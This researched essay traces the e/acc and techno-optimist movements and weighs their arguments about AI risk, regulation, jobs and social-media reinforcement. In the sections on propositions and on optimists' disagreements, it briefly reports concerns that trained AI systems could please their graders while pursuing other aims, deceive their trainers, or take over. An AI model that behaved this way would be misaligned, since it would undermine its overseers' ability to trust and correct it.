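# How accelerationist and techno-optimist communities reinforce beliefs about AI

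## Effective accelerationism and the wider techno-optimist network

Effective accelerationism (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its supporters want companies to develop AI and other technology as fast as possible. They tend to believe that the danger from AI is small, that fast development does great good, and that regulation does harm. The movement is part of a looser techno-optimist network of investors, company founders, writers and software developers, many of whom share its outlook without using the name. Their main opponents think that advanced AI could kill everyone or do damage on a similar scale.

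Many people in the network know one another, read the same posts and laugh at the same enemies, and these social ties may account for some of their agreement. Similar ties may also account for some of the agreement among their opponents.

### From a Twitter joke to a Silicon Valley label

In May 2022 a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, announced a new ideology called e/acc. According to Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, several readers replied asking what e/acc was, and Jezos later admitted that the announcement had been something of a joke. Two months later, Jezos and a second pseudonymous founder, bayeslord, set out its philosophy in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), a series of point-form notes that start from thermodynamics and end with a case against slowing AI down. The *Notes* also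 refer readers to an "original post by Swarthy", another pseudonymous writer whom accounts of e/acc usually leave out.

In its first months, the movement gathered in group chats and Twitter Spaces, the platform's live audio rooms. In *The Automation Race*, a newspaper column from December 2023, Roose recalls that the participants were mainly bored tech workers who talked politics and philosophy late at night and complained about the idea that AI threatened humanity. He also quotes the man behind the Jezos account, who said friends working on powerful technologies were getting depressed because everyone told them they were bad, so he thought, "let's make an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes."

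The term "accelerationism" comes from an older and much bleaker body of thought. Nick Land, a British philosopher, taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s and helped to found an experimental theory collective there. The philosopher Vincent Lê explains in *The no-human future* (2026) that Land came to see capitalism's constant technical innovation as the force that would finally displace humans from the centre of things. The critic Benjamin Noys coined the word in 2010 as a critical term for a related strand of French theory. Manifestos and anti-manifestos followed, and Noys looked back on them with some amusement in e-flux (2025).

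In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land describes capitalism as a positive feedback circuit, in which each increase brings on the next. In his account, commerce and industry excite each other without limit and for no purpose outside the process. Mankind, he writes, is "its temporary host, not its master." In 2013, left-wing writers tried to claim acceleration for an anti-capitalist politics. Land dismissed the attempt because he considers whatever speeds society up in this way to be capital.

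E/acc's founders adopted Land's idea of capitalism as a kind of intelligence and credited him for it, but dropped his indifference to whether this is good. Lê regards their cheerful version as a misreading of Land. The word "accelerationism" has a third use, among white supremacists who hope that terrorism will cause social collapse. Lê treats that as a separate ideology that contradicts the technologists'.

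The first half of the name is a jab at effective altruism, of which more below.

Wealthy and well-known people began to join the movement in 2023. By early September, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Garry Tan, president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, had added the "e/acc" tag to their profiles, according to The Irish Times' *Tech titans push for their utopia but at what cost* (2023). Asparouhova also lists founders of the software companies Notion and Intercom as interested figures. On 16 October, Andreessen named Beff Jezos and Bayeslord among his "patron saints" in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), alongside Adam Smith, Friedrich Hayek and Land. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, replied to a Jezos tweet, "you cannot out-accelerate me". This was banter rather than evidence that he had joined the movement, and the same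 year he told the US Senate that his company wanted to work with the government to prevent harm.

In November, hundreds of people packed a San Francisco nightclub for a party called "Keep AI Open", with a banner reading "Accelerate or Die". The musician Grimes played a set. In a Twitter Space that March, she had warned e/acc's founders that they were frightening people into lobbying for regulation.

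In December 2023, Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a 31-year-old French-Canadian physicist. Mollman (2023), in *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space*, describes him as a former quantum computing engineer at Google and the founder of Extropic, a start-up that was developing AI hardware. Most of his readers had not known that e/acc's best-known voice had a business interest in AI. Dirt, a culture newsletter, put his following at 67,100 when Forbes named him, and noted that e/acc's supporters call the movement leaderless. Roose saw no drop in the supporters' enthusiasm. By the end of the month, Verdon was giving long podcast interviews under his own name.

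### Effective altruism and the AI safety community

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement whose members use evidence and careful reasoning to try to do the most good they can. They began by asking which charitable donations helped people most for the money. A large part of the movement later turned to AI, reasoning that if a technology might destroy humanity, even a modest reduction in that risk could outweigh almost any other good deed. EA has since supplied much of the money and many of the staff for work on AI safety. Molly White observes in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that many people outside Silicon Valley heard of EA only through the rise and fall of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. EA and e/acc differ most sharply over money. Mother Jones quotes a post in which Jezos calls giving to charity a waste and recommends investing in inspiring start-ups.

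The AI safety community consists of researchers, funders and campaigners who treat catastrophic risk from AI as a serious possibility. It partly overlaps with EA, but its roots are older. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, turned to these risks in 2005. A year later, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias. LessWrong, a forum where people worried about these risks gathered, grew out of that blog. According to Asparouhova in The New Atlantis, the tech industry long regarded the community with goodwill and occasionally donated to it.

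That changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause work for at least six months on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Over a thousand people signed at first, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. In May leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a shorter statement about the "risk of extinction from AI". E/acc was nearly a year old when the first letter appeared, but the letters made its complaint topical because some of the people building the technology were now publicly warning of its dangers.

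### Four overlapping groups

Commentators often use "e/acc" for everyone on the optimistic side of the AI debate. Used this way, the term covers at least four groups, and evidence about one may not apply to the others.

Self-described e/accs put the tag in their profiles, post under it and go to the parties. The nightclub crowd Roose described was mostly young and mostly male. Anyone can adopt the label and there is no register, so nobody knows how many e/accs there are. They split about evenly between left and right in an informal Twitter poll that Asparouhova cites, though it may not be representative. She also notes that many of the technologists who warmed to e/acc do not work on AI. The founders of e/acc do not reject safety research outright. Bayeslord has complained about tweets claiming that they do, and says e/acc values work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend),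 which he likes to call reliability engineering. He objects to people who want to let fear determine the pace of AI development.

Techno-optimist investors and founders fund or run AI companies. Andreessen belongs to both this group and the e/accs, as do, more loosely, people like the investor Joe Lonsdale, who had Verdon on his podcast for an admiring episode, *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*. Not all venture capitalists belong to the group. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) described venture firms as taking sides over how fast AI should go and who should oversee it. Members can also be more moderate in practice than in their writing. Andreessen's manifesto lists "trust and safety" among the names of a long campaign to demoralise society, but as Axios pointed out, he sat on the board of Meta, which employs many people to do that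 work, and his own firm has a written code of ethics.

Open-source developers publish their code for anyone to use. In AI, they often release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Their commitment to openness predates e/acc. Programmers in the late 1990s and early 2000s insisted that nobody should restrict what others did with free code or hold its authors liable for it, and technologists fought American export controls that had classed cryptographic software as a munition. E/accs now support open release too, but a developer can support it and still worry about AI. Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI became known for an openly released image generator, signed the March 2023 letter.

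Finally, some technical optimists reject the e/acc label. These researchers and engineers think catastrophe is unlikely because of how AI systems are built and trained, and they want no part of e/acc's cosmic philosophy or its manners. If people with no allegiance to the movement and no patron to please reach the same low estimate of risk, the estimate probably does not depend on the movement. However, they are not a true control group, because their colleagues and employers may also influence their views.

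The wider network is older than e/acc. Asparouhova traces it to the public backlash against tech companies after the 2016 American election, when people in the industry split into factions in search of a purpose. Some followed the economist Tyler Cowen and the Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison, who called in 2019 for a new science of progress. Some went into San Francisco politics, as Tan did, and others read Land. Much of e/acc's audience had therefore formed before Jezos began to tweet.

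### Why members of a group agree

Suppose a club swims in the sea all winter, and nineteen of its twenty members say cold water keeps them healthy. How did they come to agree?

Members of effective accelerationist and techno-optimist communities may have held their beliefs about AI before they joined. Through sorting, people join a group because they already hold its beliefs, and people who don't hold them stay away or leave. A group can therefore share a belief without anyone having changed their mind.

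A newcomer may instead join for the company, with no view on whether the sea prevents colds. Every Sunday she hears that it has kept somebody free of them, and she notices how warmly the others respond. By spring she is telling the same story and believes it. This is conformity, in which people move toward a group's beliefs after joining it, because of approval, deference or pressure.

The members may also all sleep better on the days they swim, and nearly all of them may have concluded separately that the water does them good. In that case, they share the belief because they reason alike from the same evidence, and an outsider with that evidence would probably agree with them.

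Any of these will produce nineteen out of twenty, so an observer cannot tell from the headcount alone which one is at work. They also occur together. If the swimmers who fell ill have left, those who remain compare notes only with people the cold suited, and they may reason soundly from a skewed sample.

E/acc shows some signs of sorting, conformity and reliance on shared evidence, but none are conclusive. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a self-described radical libertarian reports that he looked for reasons not to call himself an e/acc and found none, because the movement was about the things he used to discuss on the mailing lists of the extropians, an earlier group of technological optimists. That looks like sorting, where people join a group because they already share its views. Verdon's wish to make heroes of engineers shows that he meant to offer approval,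 which can encourage conformity, but it doesn't show that anyone changed their estimate of the risk to get it. Andreessen tells readers that they too will become techno-optimists if they read the people on his list. He is appealing to shared evidence, but he chose that evidence, and the list includes no one from the AI safety community. A newcomer who learns about AI only from LessWrong similarly relies on evidence selected by the other side.

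People formed firm opinions early about whether optimists' beliefs cohere for the same reasons as pessimists'. E/acc's founders believed that a monoculture had captured the tech world, in effect accusing the cautious of conformity. White, in Citation Needed, considered both e/acc and EA a thin layer of philosophy over the industry's old impulses. But even if the two camps looked equally uniform from outside, they could have become so in different ways, for example one mainly by sorting and the other by deference to a few admired thinkers.

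A belief can be true even if people hold it for social reasons. Most people think the Earth goes round the Sun because a teacher told them so, and they are right. Testing a belief requires studying its subject as well as how people came to hold it. The social history does affect how much their agreement is worth as evidence. Twenty people who each looked into a question provide much stronger evidence than one person who did and nineteen who adopted that person's view. The same discount applies to a thousand e/acc tags and to a thousand signatures on a letter asking for a pause in AI development, but it doesn't affect the arguments for either position.

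## What techno-optimists believe about AI, and which beliefs depend on one another

Techno-optimists usually hold several opinions about AI, for example that it won't turn against its makers, that governments should leave it alone and that it will create more jobs than it destroys. A belief package is a set of opinions that people usually hold together, whether or not one follows from another. If the opinions follow from one another, anyone who accepts the first has a reason to accept the rest, and the combination can be explained without social pressure. Otherwise, something else probably explains it, such as an older political outlook, a financial interest or the influence of friends.

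### From thermodynamics to free markets

Beff Jezos and bayeslord begin their *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* with physics, drawing on the physicist Jeremy England's work on matter that an outside source keeps supplying with energy. Under some conditions, such matter tends to rearrange itself so that it absorbs more of the energy and gives it off as heat, a process called dissipative adaptation. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy, which roughly means energy too spread out to do any work.

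They explain everything else as a special case of this process. They argue that living things copy themselves because more copies use up more energy. Evolution favours whatever copies itself best, and intelligence is a faster version of evolution because it lets a creature notice useful patterns within its own lifetime. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" made of many minds. Techno-optimists conclude that capitalism is a form of intelligence, because it makes these meta-organisms compete for resources, which tend to flow to the ones that are useful to civilisation.

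The case against regulation comes next. Jezos and bayeslord cite a theorem by the geneticist Ronald Fisher, which in its simplest form is

$$\frac{d\bar{w}}{dt} = \mathrm{Var}(w)$$

Here $w$ is the fitness of each member of a population, meaning how fast it reproduces, and $\bar{w}$ is the average. Average fitness rises faster when members differ more in fitness, and selection cannot raise it if they are all identical. By analogy, regulators who make every company build AI in the same way leave the market with less to select from. The founders add that regulators cannot know enough about a complex economy to steer it, and may be corrupt. In a footnote, they look forward to an archipelago of competing "network states", an idea they take from the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan.

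The analogy has two weaknesses. First, fitness in Fisher's theorem means only success at reproducing, which weeds and viruses also have, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that whatever spreads will be good for people. Second, variety helps a population only if the population survives its failed experiments. Customers who buy a bad phone can choose a different one next time, but if one company's AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. The argument for variety therefore assumes that people would survive any single mistake, which the AI safety community disputes.

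Jezos and bayeslord declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" of life. They think intelligence will have to move into machines to spread to the stars, and they expect later generations to find our attachment to the human form as parochial as the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. They respond to the worry that the machines might be intelligent but feel nothing by arguing that conscious minds will outcompete unconscious ones. They offer no evidence for this, and if they are wrong, the future they recommend might contain no conscious beings.

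### Whether people should want what the universe favours

England's mathematics supports much less than e/acc's founders need. A detailed critique, *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, accepts his derivation and disputes its use. England built on a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999, which compares the chance of a process running backwards with the chance of it running forwards:

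$$\frac{P(\text{backwards})}{P(\text{forwards})} = e^{-\Delta S}$$

$\Delta S$ is the entropy that the process adds to its surroundings, in suitable units. When a billiard ball rolls to a stop, friction warms the cloth a little. In principle the cloth could return that heat and send the ball back, but this is so unlikely that nobody will ever see it happen.

England extended this to compare two states a system might end up in. Which is likelier depends on four things: how close each state is to thermal equilibrium, how easily the system could return to where it started, how much energy it dissipates on the way, and how consistently it does so. More dissipation makes a state likelier only if the other three are equal, and they rarely are. The critique gives the example of a tree. Sunlight turns into heat whether it lands on a leaf or on bare soil, so dissipation gives the tree no advantage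 over dirt. Mercury receives roughly as much total sunlight as the Earth and has no life. England's result also requires an outside source of energy, and as far as anyone knows, the universe as a whole doesn't have one.

Even if the physics worked, it would not by itself imply anything about what people ought to do. Philosophers since David Hume have made this point about any statement of what happens. For most of history a large share of infants died of natural causes, and few people think doctors should have accepted this. A reader commenting under the *Notes* made the same point by imagining a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the will of the universe is for her body to fertilise the soil.

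It is also unclear why anyone would need to help machine intelligence spread. If the universe really made its spread inevitable, a movement to bring it about would have little to do, and if people can prevent it, they need a reason to let it happen.

An e/acc could supply the reason by adding the premise that more intelligence is good, whoever or whatever has it. Jezos and bayeslord come close to this when they write about what follows "if one seeks to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe". With that premise, their conclusion is reasonable. But the moral argument then depends on the premise, which a reader who cares about people in particular can reject without getting any of the physics wrong.

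### Andreessen's case for AI

Marc Andreessen makes a more conventional argument. *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023) starts from research linking human intelligence to better health, income and much else. He argues that these should improve further if AI gives everyone more intelligence to draw on. He expects every child to have an endlessly patient AI tutor and every scientist an AI collaborator, and he thinks fewer people will die in wars because generals will get better advice.

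His manifesto of that October extends the argument to the whole economy. Andreessen writes that growth is the source of everything good and that technology is the only unlimited source of growth. He calls the market "a discovery machine, a form of intelligence", much as Jezos and bayeslord do, and supports this with Friedrich Hayek's point that no planner can collect the knowledge scattered among millions of buyers and sellers. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. He describes techno-optimism as a material philosophy rather than a political one. Meyer (2023) disagreed the next day in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.

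Andreessen named Jezos as a patron saint, yet they disagree about whether AI will be alive. Jezos hopes it will be the next stage of life. Andreessen thinks it will never be alive. In his June essay he says AI is no more likely to come to life than a toaster, and in the manifesto he insists that the machines work for us. Someone who is relaxed about AI because they share Andreessen's view ought to be alarmed by Jezos's forecast.

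Andreessen also describes AI inconsistently. In his marginal notes on the June essay, the writer Alan Jacobs observed that Andreessen presents AI as infinitely compassionate when he describes tutors, but as merely code that wants nothing when he describes the danger.

Andreessen's firm still promotes these arguments. On 1 January 2026 it reposted a 2023 podcast, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*. In an undated episode, *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity*, Andreessen again predicts that AI will expand human abilities rather than replace them.

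### Seven propositions

Most of the techno-optimist case about AI comes down to seven claims, all of which Andreessen makes in some form.

- AI is unlikely to take over. It has no goals of its own, he argues, because evolution never shaped it to fight for survival.
- Misuse is manageable. He agrees that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, but nearly everything they might do with it is already illegal, and the people defending against them will have AI too.
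- Open release is safe. He wants no legal barriers to open-source AI. His argument is mainly that it is useful and impossible to stop, which is a little different from safe.
- Regulation entrenches incumbents. Sincere reformers, whom he calls Baptists after the supporters of Prohibition, give cover to "bootleggers", the businesses that profit when rules keep out competitors. He points to the American banking reforms of 2010, after which the biggest banks grew bigger.
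- Jobs will recover. Machines make goods cheaper, people spend what they save on other things, and somebody has to make those.
- Delay costs lives. AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and much else, and in the manifesto he calls preventing such AI a form of murder.
- China must not lead. He believes that the Chinese Communist Party wants AI for controlling populations and would export it for that purpose.

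### Which claims support each other

Of the seven beliefs, support for open release depends most on the others. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, nobody can recall them, so release is safe only if the model won't act against people on its own and those who download it can't do too much damage with it. Anyone who begins to doubt either condition should also become less sure about open release. But a person can oppose releasing the most capable models and still think an AI takeover is very unlikely.

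Andreessen is calm about AI takeover because he thinks AI will do what its owners want. That belief makes the separate question of misuse a little harder to answer, because an AI that obeys its owner would also be useful to a poisoner.

The claim that delaying AI causes deaths is probably true if AI does produce cures, but it isn't enough to justify going fast. If, hypothetically, a one-year delay caused a million deaths, it would break even if it reduced the chance of AI killing all eight billion people alive by one in 8,000, or 0.0125 percentage points. An optimist who wants to go fast must therefore believe either that the chance of catastrophe is almost nil or that delay wouldn't reduce it.

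Racing China also makes more sense if takeover is unlikely, because a country gains little from being first to build an AI that nobody can control. Otherwise, the belief in racing China fits poorly with the other beliefs. Chinese laboratories can download open models like anyone else, and if "AI is like air", as Andreessen writes, a national lead will be hard to keep. He also wants start-ups to receive no government assistance, but wants governments to put their full power behind beating China. However, his confidence about misuse does depend partly on America staying ahead, because no American court can prosecute a foreign state and AI defences work best if the defenders have the better AI.

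Regulation could entrench incumbents whether AI is harmless or deadly. People who believe it does have a reason to want open models, which small companies can use to compete with large ones, but this belief doesn't show that those models are safe. It also doesn't show that regulation is a bad idea, since a rule might favour big companies and still prevent a disaster.

The jobs argument is largely independent of the other beliefs, and it is in some tension with the claim about delay. The more AI can do, the more deaths a delay will cause, but the less work will be left for people. Andreessen considers the possibility that AI replaces all existing human labour. He argues that prices would fall almost to zero and new industries would hire both people and AI. If AI took those jobs as well, the cycle would repeat. This explains how everyone would get cheap goods, but not why an employer would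 pay a person for work that AI does better and more cheaply. In the manifesto he appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. The principle implies that there will be something worth paying people to do, but it sets no lower limit on the wage. The NonZero Newsletter objects on more practical grounds that Andreessen relies on global job totals, while outsourcing and automation did hurt many American workers.

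The remaining pairs of beliefs have little or no logical connection. Whether jobs recover is almost irrelevant to what the Chinese government intends, and whether rules favour large firms is irrelevant to whether software can have goals.

A general trust in markets and distrust of planners connects several of these otherwise separate claims. Someone with that outlook will expect regulation to backfire, displaced workers to find new jobs, and scattered defenders to cope with misuse better than a central authority could. The NonZero Newsletter's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?* describes accelerationists as people who think faster progress is nearly always better and therefore regulation is nearly always bad. That inference also relies on distrust of planners, because without it one might expect some rules to prevent accidents that would set progress back by years. Many people had this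 outlook long before they thought about AI. The radical libertarian who found that e/acc already matched his views did not need the movement to persuade him. So someone can hold several of these beliefs, even ones with no direct logical link, without having adopted them to conform.

Libertarians have no obvious advantage over anyone else in judging whether a neural network will try to deceive the people who train it, because trusting markets does not help answer that question.

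### Optimists who accept only some of the claims

Andreessen's early readers included investors who shared his hopes for AI but rejected his view of the risks. In Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a venture investor agrees completely with Andreessen's list of benefits but objects to his dismissal of safety concerns. In *Why AI may not save the world*, a private-equity investor is "MASSIVELY bullish on AI" and thinks it might let people live almost indefinitely, but finds Andreessen's account of the risks too simple. Jacobs, by contrast, can see no plausible way for AI to kill everyone but dislikes nearly everything else in the essay.

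Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, calls himself a technological optimist in a different sense. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), he says he expects AI to become enormously powerful and is frightened by it. He wrote that Anthropic's latest model at the time sometimes seemed to act as though it knew it was a tool, and compared this to watching a pile of clothes on a chair begin to move in the dark. His view shows that someone can be confident the technology will work without being confident that it will be safe.

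The technical optimists Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are closer to Andreessen on takeover, but their reason is that developers can give AI good goals, not that AI can't have any. According to the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, "a tail risk worth considering". They point to white-box optimisation, which means that engineers can adjust the network itself, whereas a parent can only reward or punish a child. In a reply to Byrnes's post, Belrose argued that this should work even if future systems look nothing like today's language models.

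Byrnes is much more pessimistic, though he welcomed the essay as a serious argument. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* makes the more specific objection that training rewards a system for producing answers that human graders like, and a system can be good at this without being the sort of system they would like. The disagreement is over how well good behaviour in training predicts what a system will do later, when it is more capable and people are checking less. This is a machine learning question that experiments could help to answer.

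Belrose also opposes delay because she thinks it would stall alignment research. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, she predicts that researchers would have no new systems on which to test their theories, and that plausible but false speculation would become orthodoxy. If she is right, delay wouldn't make catastrophe less likely, so an optimist could oppose a pause without believing that the danger is close to zero.

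Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, combine these beliefs differently. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect it to change society over decades, because organisations take a long time to adopt new tools. They doubt that people will lose control of AI, and they would rather make society resilient to misuse than restrict who can have powerful models. An e/acc would agree on both points. But Narayanan and Kapoor reject the sudden leap to abundance that Andreessen looks forward to, and without that leap, a year's delay seems much less harmful.

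These writers give at least four reasons for not fearing takeover: AI can't want anything, its wants are easy to shape, it will arrive slowly enough to manage, or it will replace us and that is fine. These can't all be true. The arguments alone don't show whether several people independently found different flaws in the case for doom, which would be reassuring, or whether some wanted the conclusion first and then chose a convenient argument.

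### Whether e/acc has a shared worldview

In June 2026 Katja Grace, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether e/acc was much of a movement. Journalists and documentary makers kept treating it as the other side of the debate, yet she could think of very few notable members, and the three or so she had spoken to each had their own unusual views. Some e/accs seemed to hope that a vastly powerful AI would replace humanity, while others seemed to think AI would be ordinary or slow enough to be safe. Nearly everyone in AI safety already accepted their usual arguments, such as that AI could cure diseases and that technology has mostly been good for people. She suspected that annoyed opponents, trolls and reporters seeking balance accounted for much of e/acc's apparent size.

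Several people replied that she was looking for too much. They argued that anyone who thinks the danger is negligible will want the benefits soon, and that most such people neither adopt the e/acc label nor spend their evenings debating it. Another respondent described the accelerationist camp as an alliance held together by policy, and said e/acc was just one route into it and its message need not match those of its allies. One recalled large meet-ups in London that no longer take place. Another, who was pro-AI but declined the e/acc label, did not think the danger was negligible. She said she could not rule out terrible outcomes but opposed banning technology regardless.

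Grace is probably right about the philosophy, since Jezos and Andreessen disagree on a question as basic as whether AI could be a form of life. But her argument is weaker against the wider techno-optimist network, whose members need only agree on what governments and companies should do. Her sample was also tiny, and most respondents were outsiders.

The AI safety community has similar divisions. Grace said that some of its members want AI development to stop while others want Anthropic to win the race. People who think the danger is high also disagree about whether a pause would help. Belrose accuses the field of collectively holding on to bad ideas, including a misleading analogy between AI training and evolution, and the assumption that advanced AIs will rigidly maximise a single goal.

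The cautious side starts with a simpler argument. A serious chance of extinction is enough reason to want something done, whatever a person thinks about jobs or China, while an optimist who wants full speed has to be right about both takeover and misuse. That advantage shrinks once the cautious propose a remedy. To support a pause, they must also believe that it would reduce the danger, that rivals would comply with it, and that whoever enforced it wouldn't abuse the power. A person can be certain that AI is dangerous and still doubt all three. Surveys can measure how often people in each camp hold such mixed views.

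## Memes, labels and rewards on social media

Marc Andreessen and Beff Jezos disagree about whether AI could ever be alive, yet both have used the tag "e/acc". Anyone can add it to a display name without agreeing to anything in particular. If people in the movement share opinions that don't follow from one another, the tag may be part of the reason, because it lets strangers recognise and reward each other before discussing anything.

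### How a badge could change someone's mind

Know Your Meme's *What Is 'Effective Accelerationism,' The AI-Inspired Ideology?* dates the first uses of the label to 31 May and 1 June 2022, when three Twitter users took credit for "inventing a new philosophy with the boys". The label impressed few people at first. The New Atlantis quotes the political scientist Samo Burja, who said that accelerationism was now just a buzzword.

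By late 2023, Twitter users were displaying "e/acc" in their profiles as a badge. Santiago Cortés reports in *E/acc rising* that Daniel Bashir, an engineer and an editor at the AI publication The Gradient, had noticed it on more and more profiles. Some belonged to well-known investors, but many more belonged to ordinary users. One Twitter user called such labels "pronouns for tech people". Ruby Justice Thelot, who teaches design and media theory, compared them to naming your university in your profile, since people like to associate themselves with something that reflects well on them.

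Suppose a programmer adds the tag because she is tired of reading that her industry ruins everything. She has no opinion on whether AI could escape human control. Other people with the tag notice hers, follow her and laugh at her jokes. Her post about a software bug gets three likes, and her post making fun of AI regulation gets sixty. She starts writing more posts like the second one, which doesn't require her to be cynical. Meanwhile, her new acquaintances fill her feed with reasons to think AI is safe. Six months later, a friend asks whether she really believes that an AI takeover is impossible. She sincerely says yes, because she has been posting as though it were and the arguments she remembers all support that view.

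Some of these steps are easy to find in e/acc's history. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind the Jezos account, told Forbes that he was "just a gentle Canadian" and that the intensity of his online character was "what gets algorithmically amplified". He was describing how rewards had shaped his own posts. There is much less evidence for the last step, in which the programmer's opinions change to match her posts. She might equally have held all these opinions before she added the tag, in which case her new friends changed only how often she expressed them.

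The obvious check would be to compare what people wrote before and after they adopted the tag. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, or even a count of e/acc profiles or posts over time. Descriptions of the movement's growth rely on impressions like Bashir's and on the follower numbers of a few famous accounts.

### What likes do to outrage

The best evidence that social rewards change what people post comes from research on anger. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) covers 7,331 Twitter users and 12.7 million tweets. About half the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court, and the rest about an airline that forcibly removed a passenger from an overbooked plane. The researchers trained software on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognise moral outrage, defined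 as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish.

Brady and colleagues then looked at whether users who got more likes and shares for outrage on one day expressed more of it the next day they tweeted. They controlled for how often people tweeted, how many followers they had and how much attention their other tweets received. When the feedback doubled, outrage rose by 2–3%, so someone who would otherwise have posted 40 outraged tweets would post about 41. They argue that small effects can add up across a large network. The effect was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer, so a newcomer may respond more than the average user.

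Users whose contacts held more extreme political views expressed more outrage, even after the researchers controlled for the users' own politics. These users were also less sensitive to likes, perhaps because they could already see from their feeds how the people around them talked. But angry people may also choose to follow extreme accounts, and the researchers acknowledge that their Twitter data can't rule this out.

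They therefore ran two experiments, each with 120 participants. The participants scrolled through 12 tweets from an invented network, nine of which expressed outrage for some participants and none for the others. Over the next 30 rounds, they chose which of two tweets to post and tried to collect as many likes as possible. In the first experiment, participants who had seen the outraged feed picked the outraged tweet in the first round at odds of about five to one. Outraged tweets earned more likes regardless of which feed participants had seen, and both groups chose them more often as the rounds went on.

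Because the researchers assigned the feeds at random, sorting can't explain the difference between the groups. However, they told participants to work out what the network liked, gave them an incentive to post it, and had them choose from tweets that other people had written. The experiments show that people can pick up a crowd's tastes very quickly, but not that anyone came to feel or believe what they posted. Brady and colleagues point out that they measured only the expression of outrage and didn't directly measure the emotion.

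A separate study, *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging*, used people's own reports of their feelings. When people used Twitter, they reported outrage about a fifth of a standard deviation above their own usual level. But feeling outraged is different from holding a belief about AI. A person can be furious with a regulator without having any idea how likely an AI is to disobey its makers.

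It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond outrage. When Brady and colleagues repeated their analysis for negative posts in general, they found a smaller effect among the politically engaged users and none among the others. Likes may therefore reinforce some kinds of posts more than others, and nobody has tested their effect on cheerful predictions about technology. Much e/acc posting is hostile as well as cheerful, though, and *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* reports that people share posts about political opponents more than posts about their own side.

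Some writers attribute the appeal of likes to the brain's reward system. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a review of work on status and polarisation, treats outrage partly as a way of signalling status. It calls the neural explanation hypothetical, but the behavioural evidence doesn't depend on that explanation.

### Why it helped that e/acc was a joke

In his launch tweet, Jezos called e/acc a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", a self-mocking way to introduce a philosophy. This irony lets a programmer add the tag and say she was joking if a colleague disapproves, or decide she meant it if the colleague is delighted. She risks almost nothing by joining, and she can put off deciding what she thinks until she has seen how people react.

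Jokes are also hard to argue with. A critic who corrects the physics in a meme seems to have missed the point, so the meme's claim can circulate for months without anyone having to defend it. People may then mistake their familiarity with the claim for good reasons to believe it.

But irony also makes leaving easy, because someone who joined for fun may never have believed any of it and can drop the tag when it stops being funny. Even an accurate count of e/acc profiles would therefore include believers, people who enjoy the company and perhaps a few who are mocking the believers. Citation Needed makes a related complaint that adopting either the e/acc or the EA label is an easy way to brand oneself as a deep-thinking do-gooder.

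Pseudonyms make it even safer to join in. An engineer whose employer speaks seriously about AI risk can laugh at it under another name, and she can abandon the account if a prediction turns out badly. A pseudonym may also make her more dependent on her audience, because a new account lacks the standing that her qualifications and job give her. It has only its followers, so she has a good reason to write what they like. Verdon kept posting after Forbes named him, so he evidently didn't need the pseudonym by then, though it may have helped him to begin.

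*Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) traces the word "hyperstition" to the circle of earlier accelerationists around Nick Land. A hyperstition is an idea that starts as fiction and helps to bring about what it describes. Land thought capitalist economies were especially open to such ideas because confidence stimulates an economy.

E/acc itself fits the description. The movement did not exist in early May 2022, and it formed partly because people acted as though it did. Optimism about AI can also be partly self-fulfilling if it persuades investors to pay for more chips. But the number of builders who post that an AI will obey them doesn't affect whether it will.

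### Buterin's d/acc and other offshoots

By September 2023 e/acc had so many variants that one Twitter user joked, "are you Beff Jezos? name 10 e/acc forks". Santiago Cortés put the number at seven or more. That November Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, introduced the most substantial offshoot, d/acc, in his essay "My techno-optimism". Fortune (2023) describes the essay as a 10,000-word response to Andreessen's manifesto.

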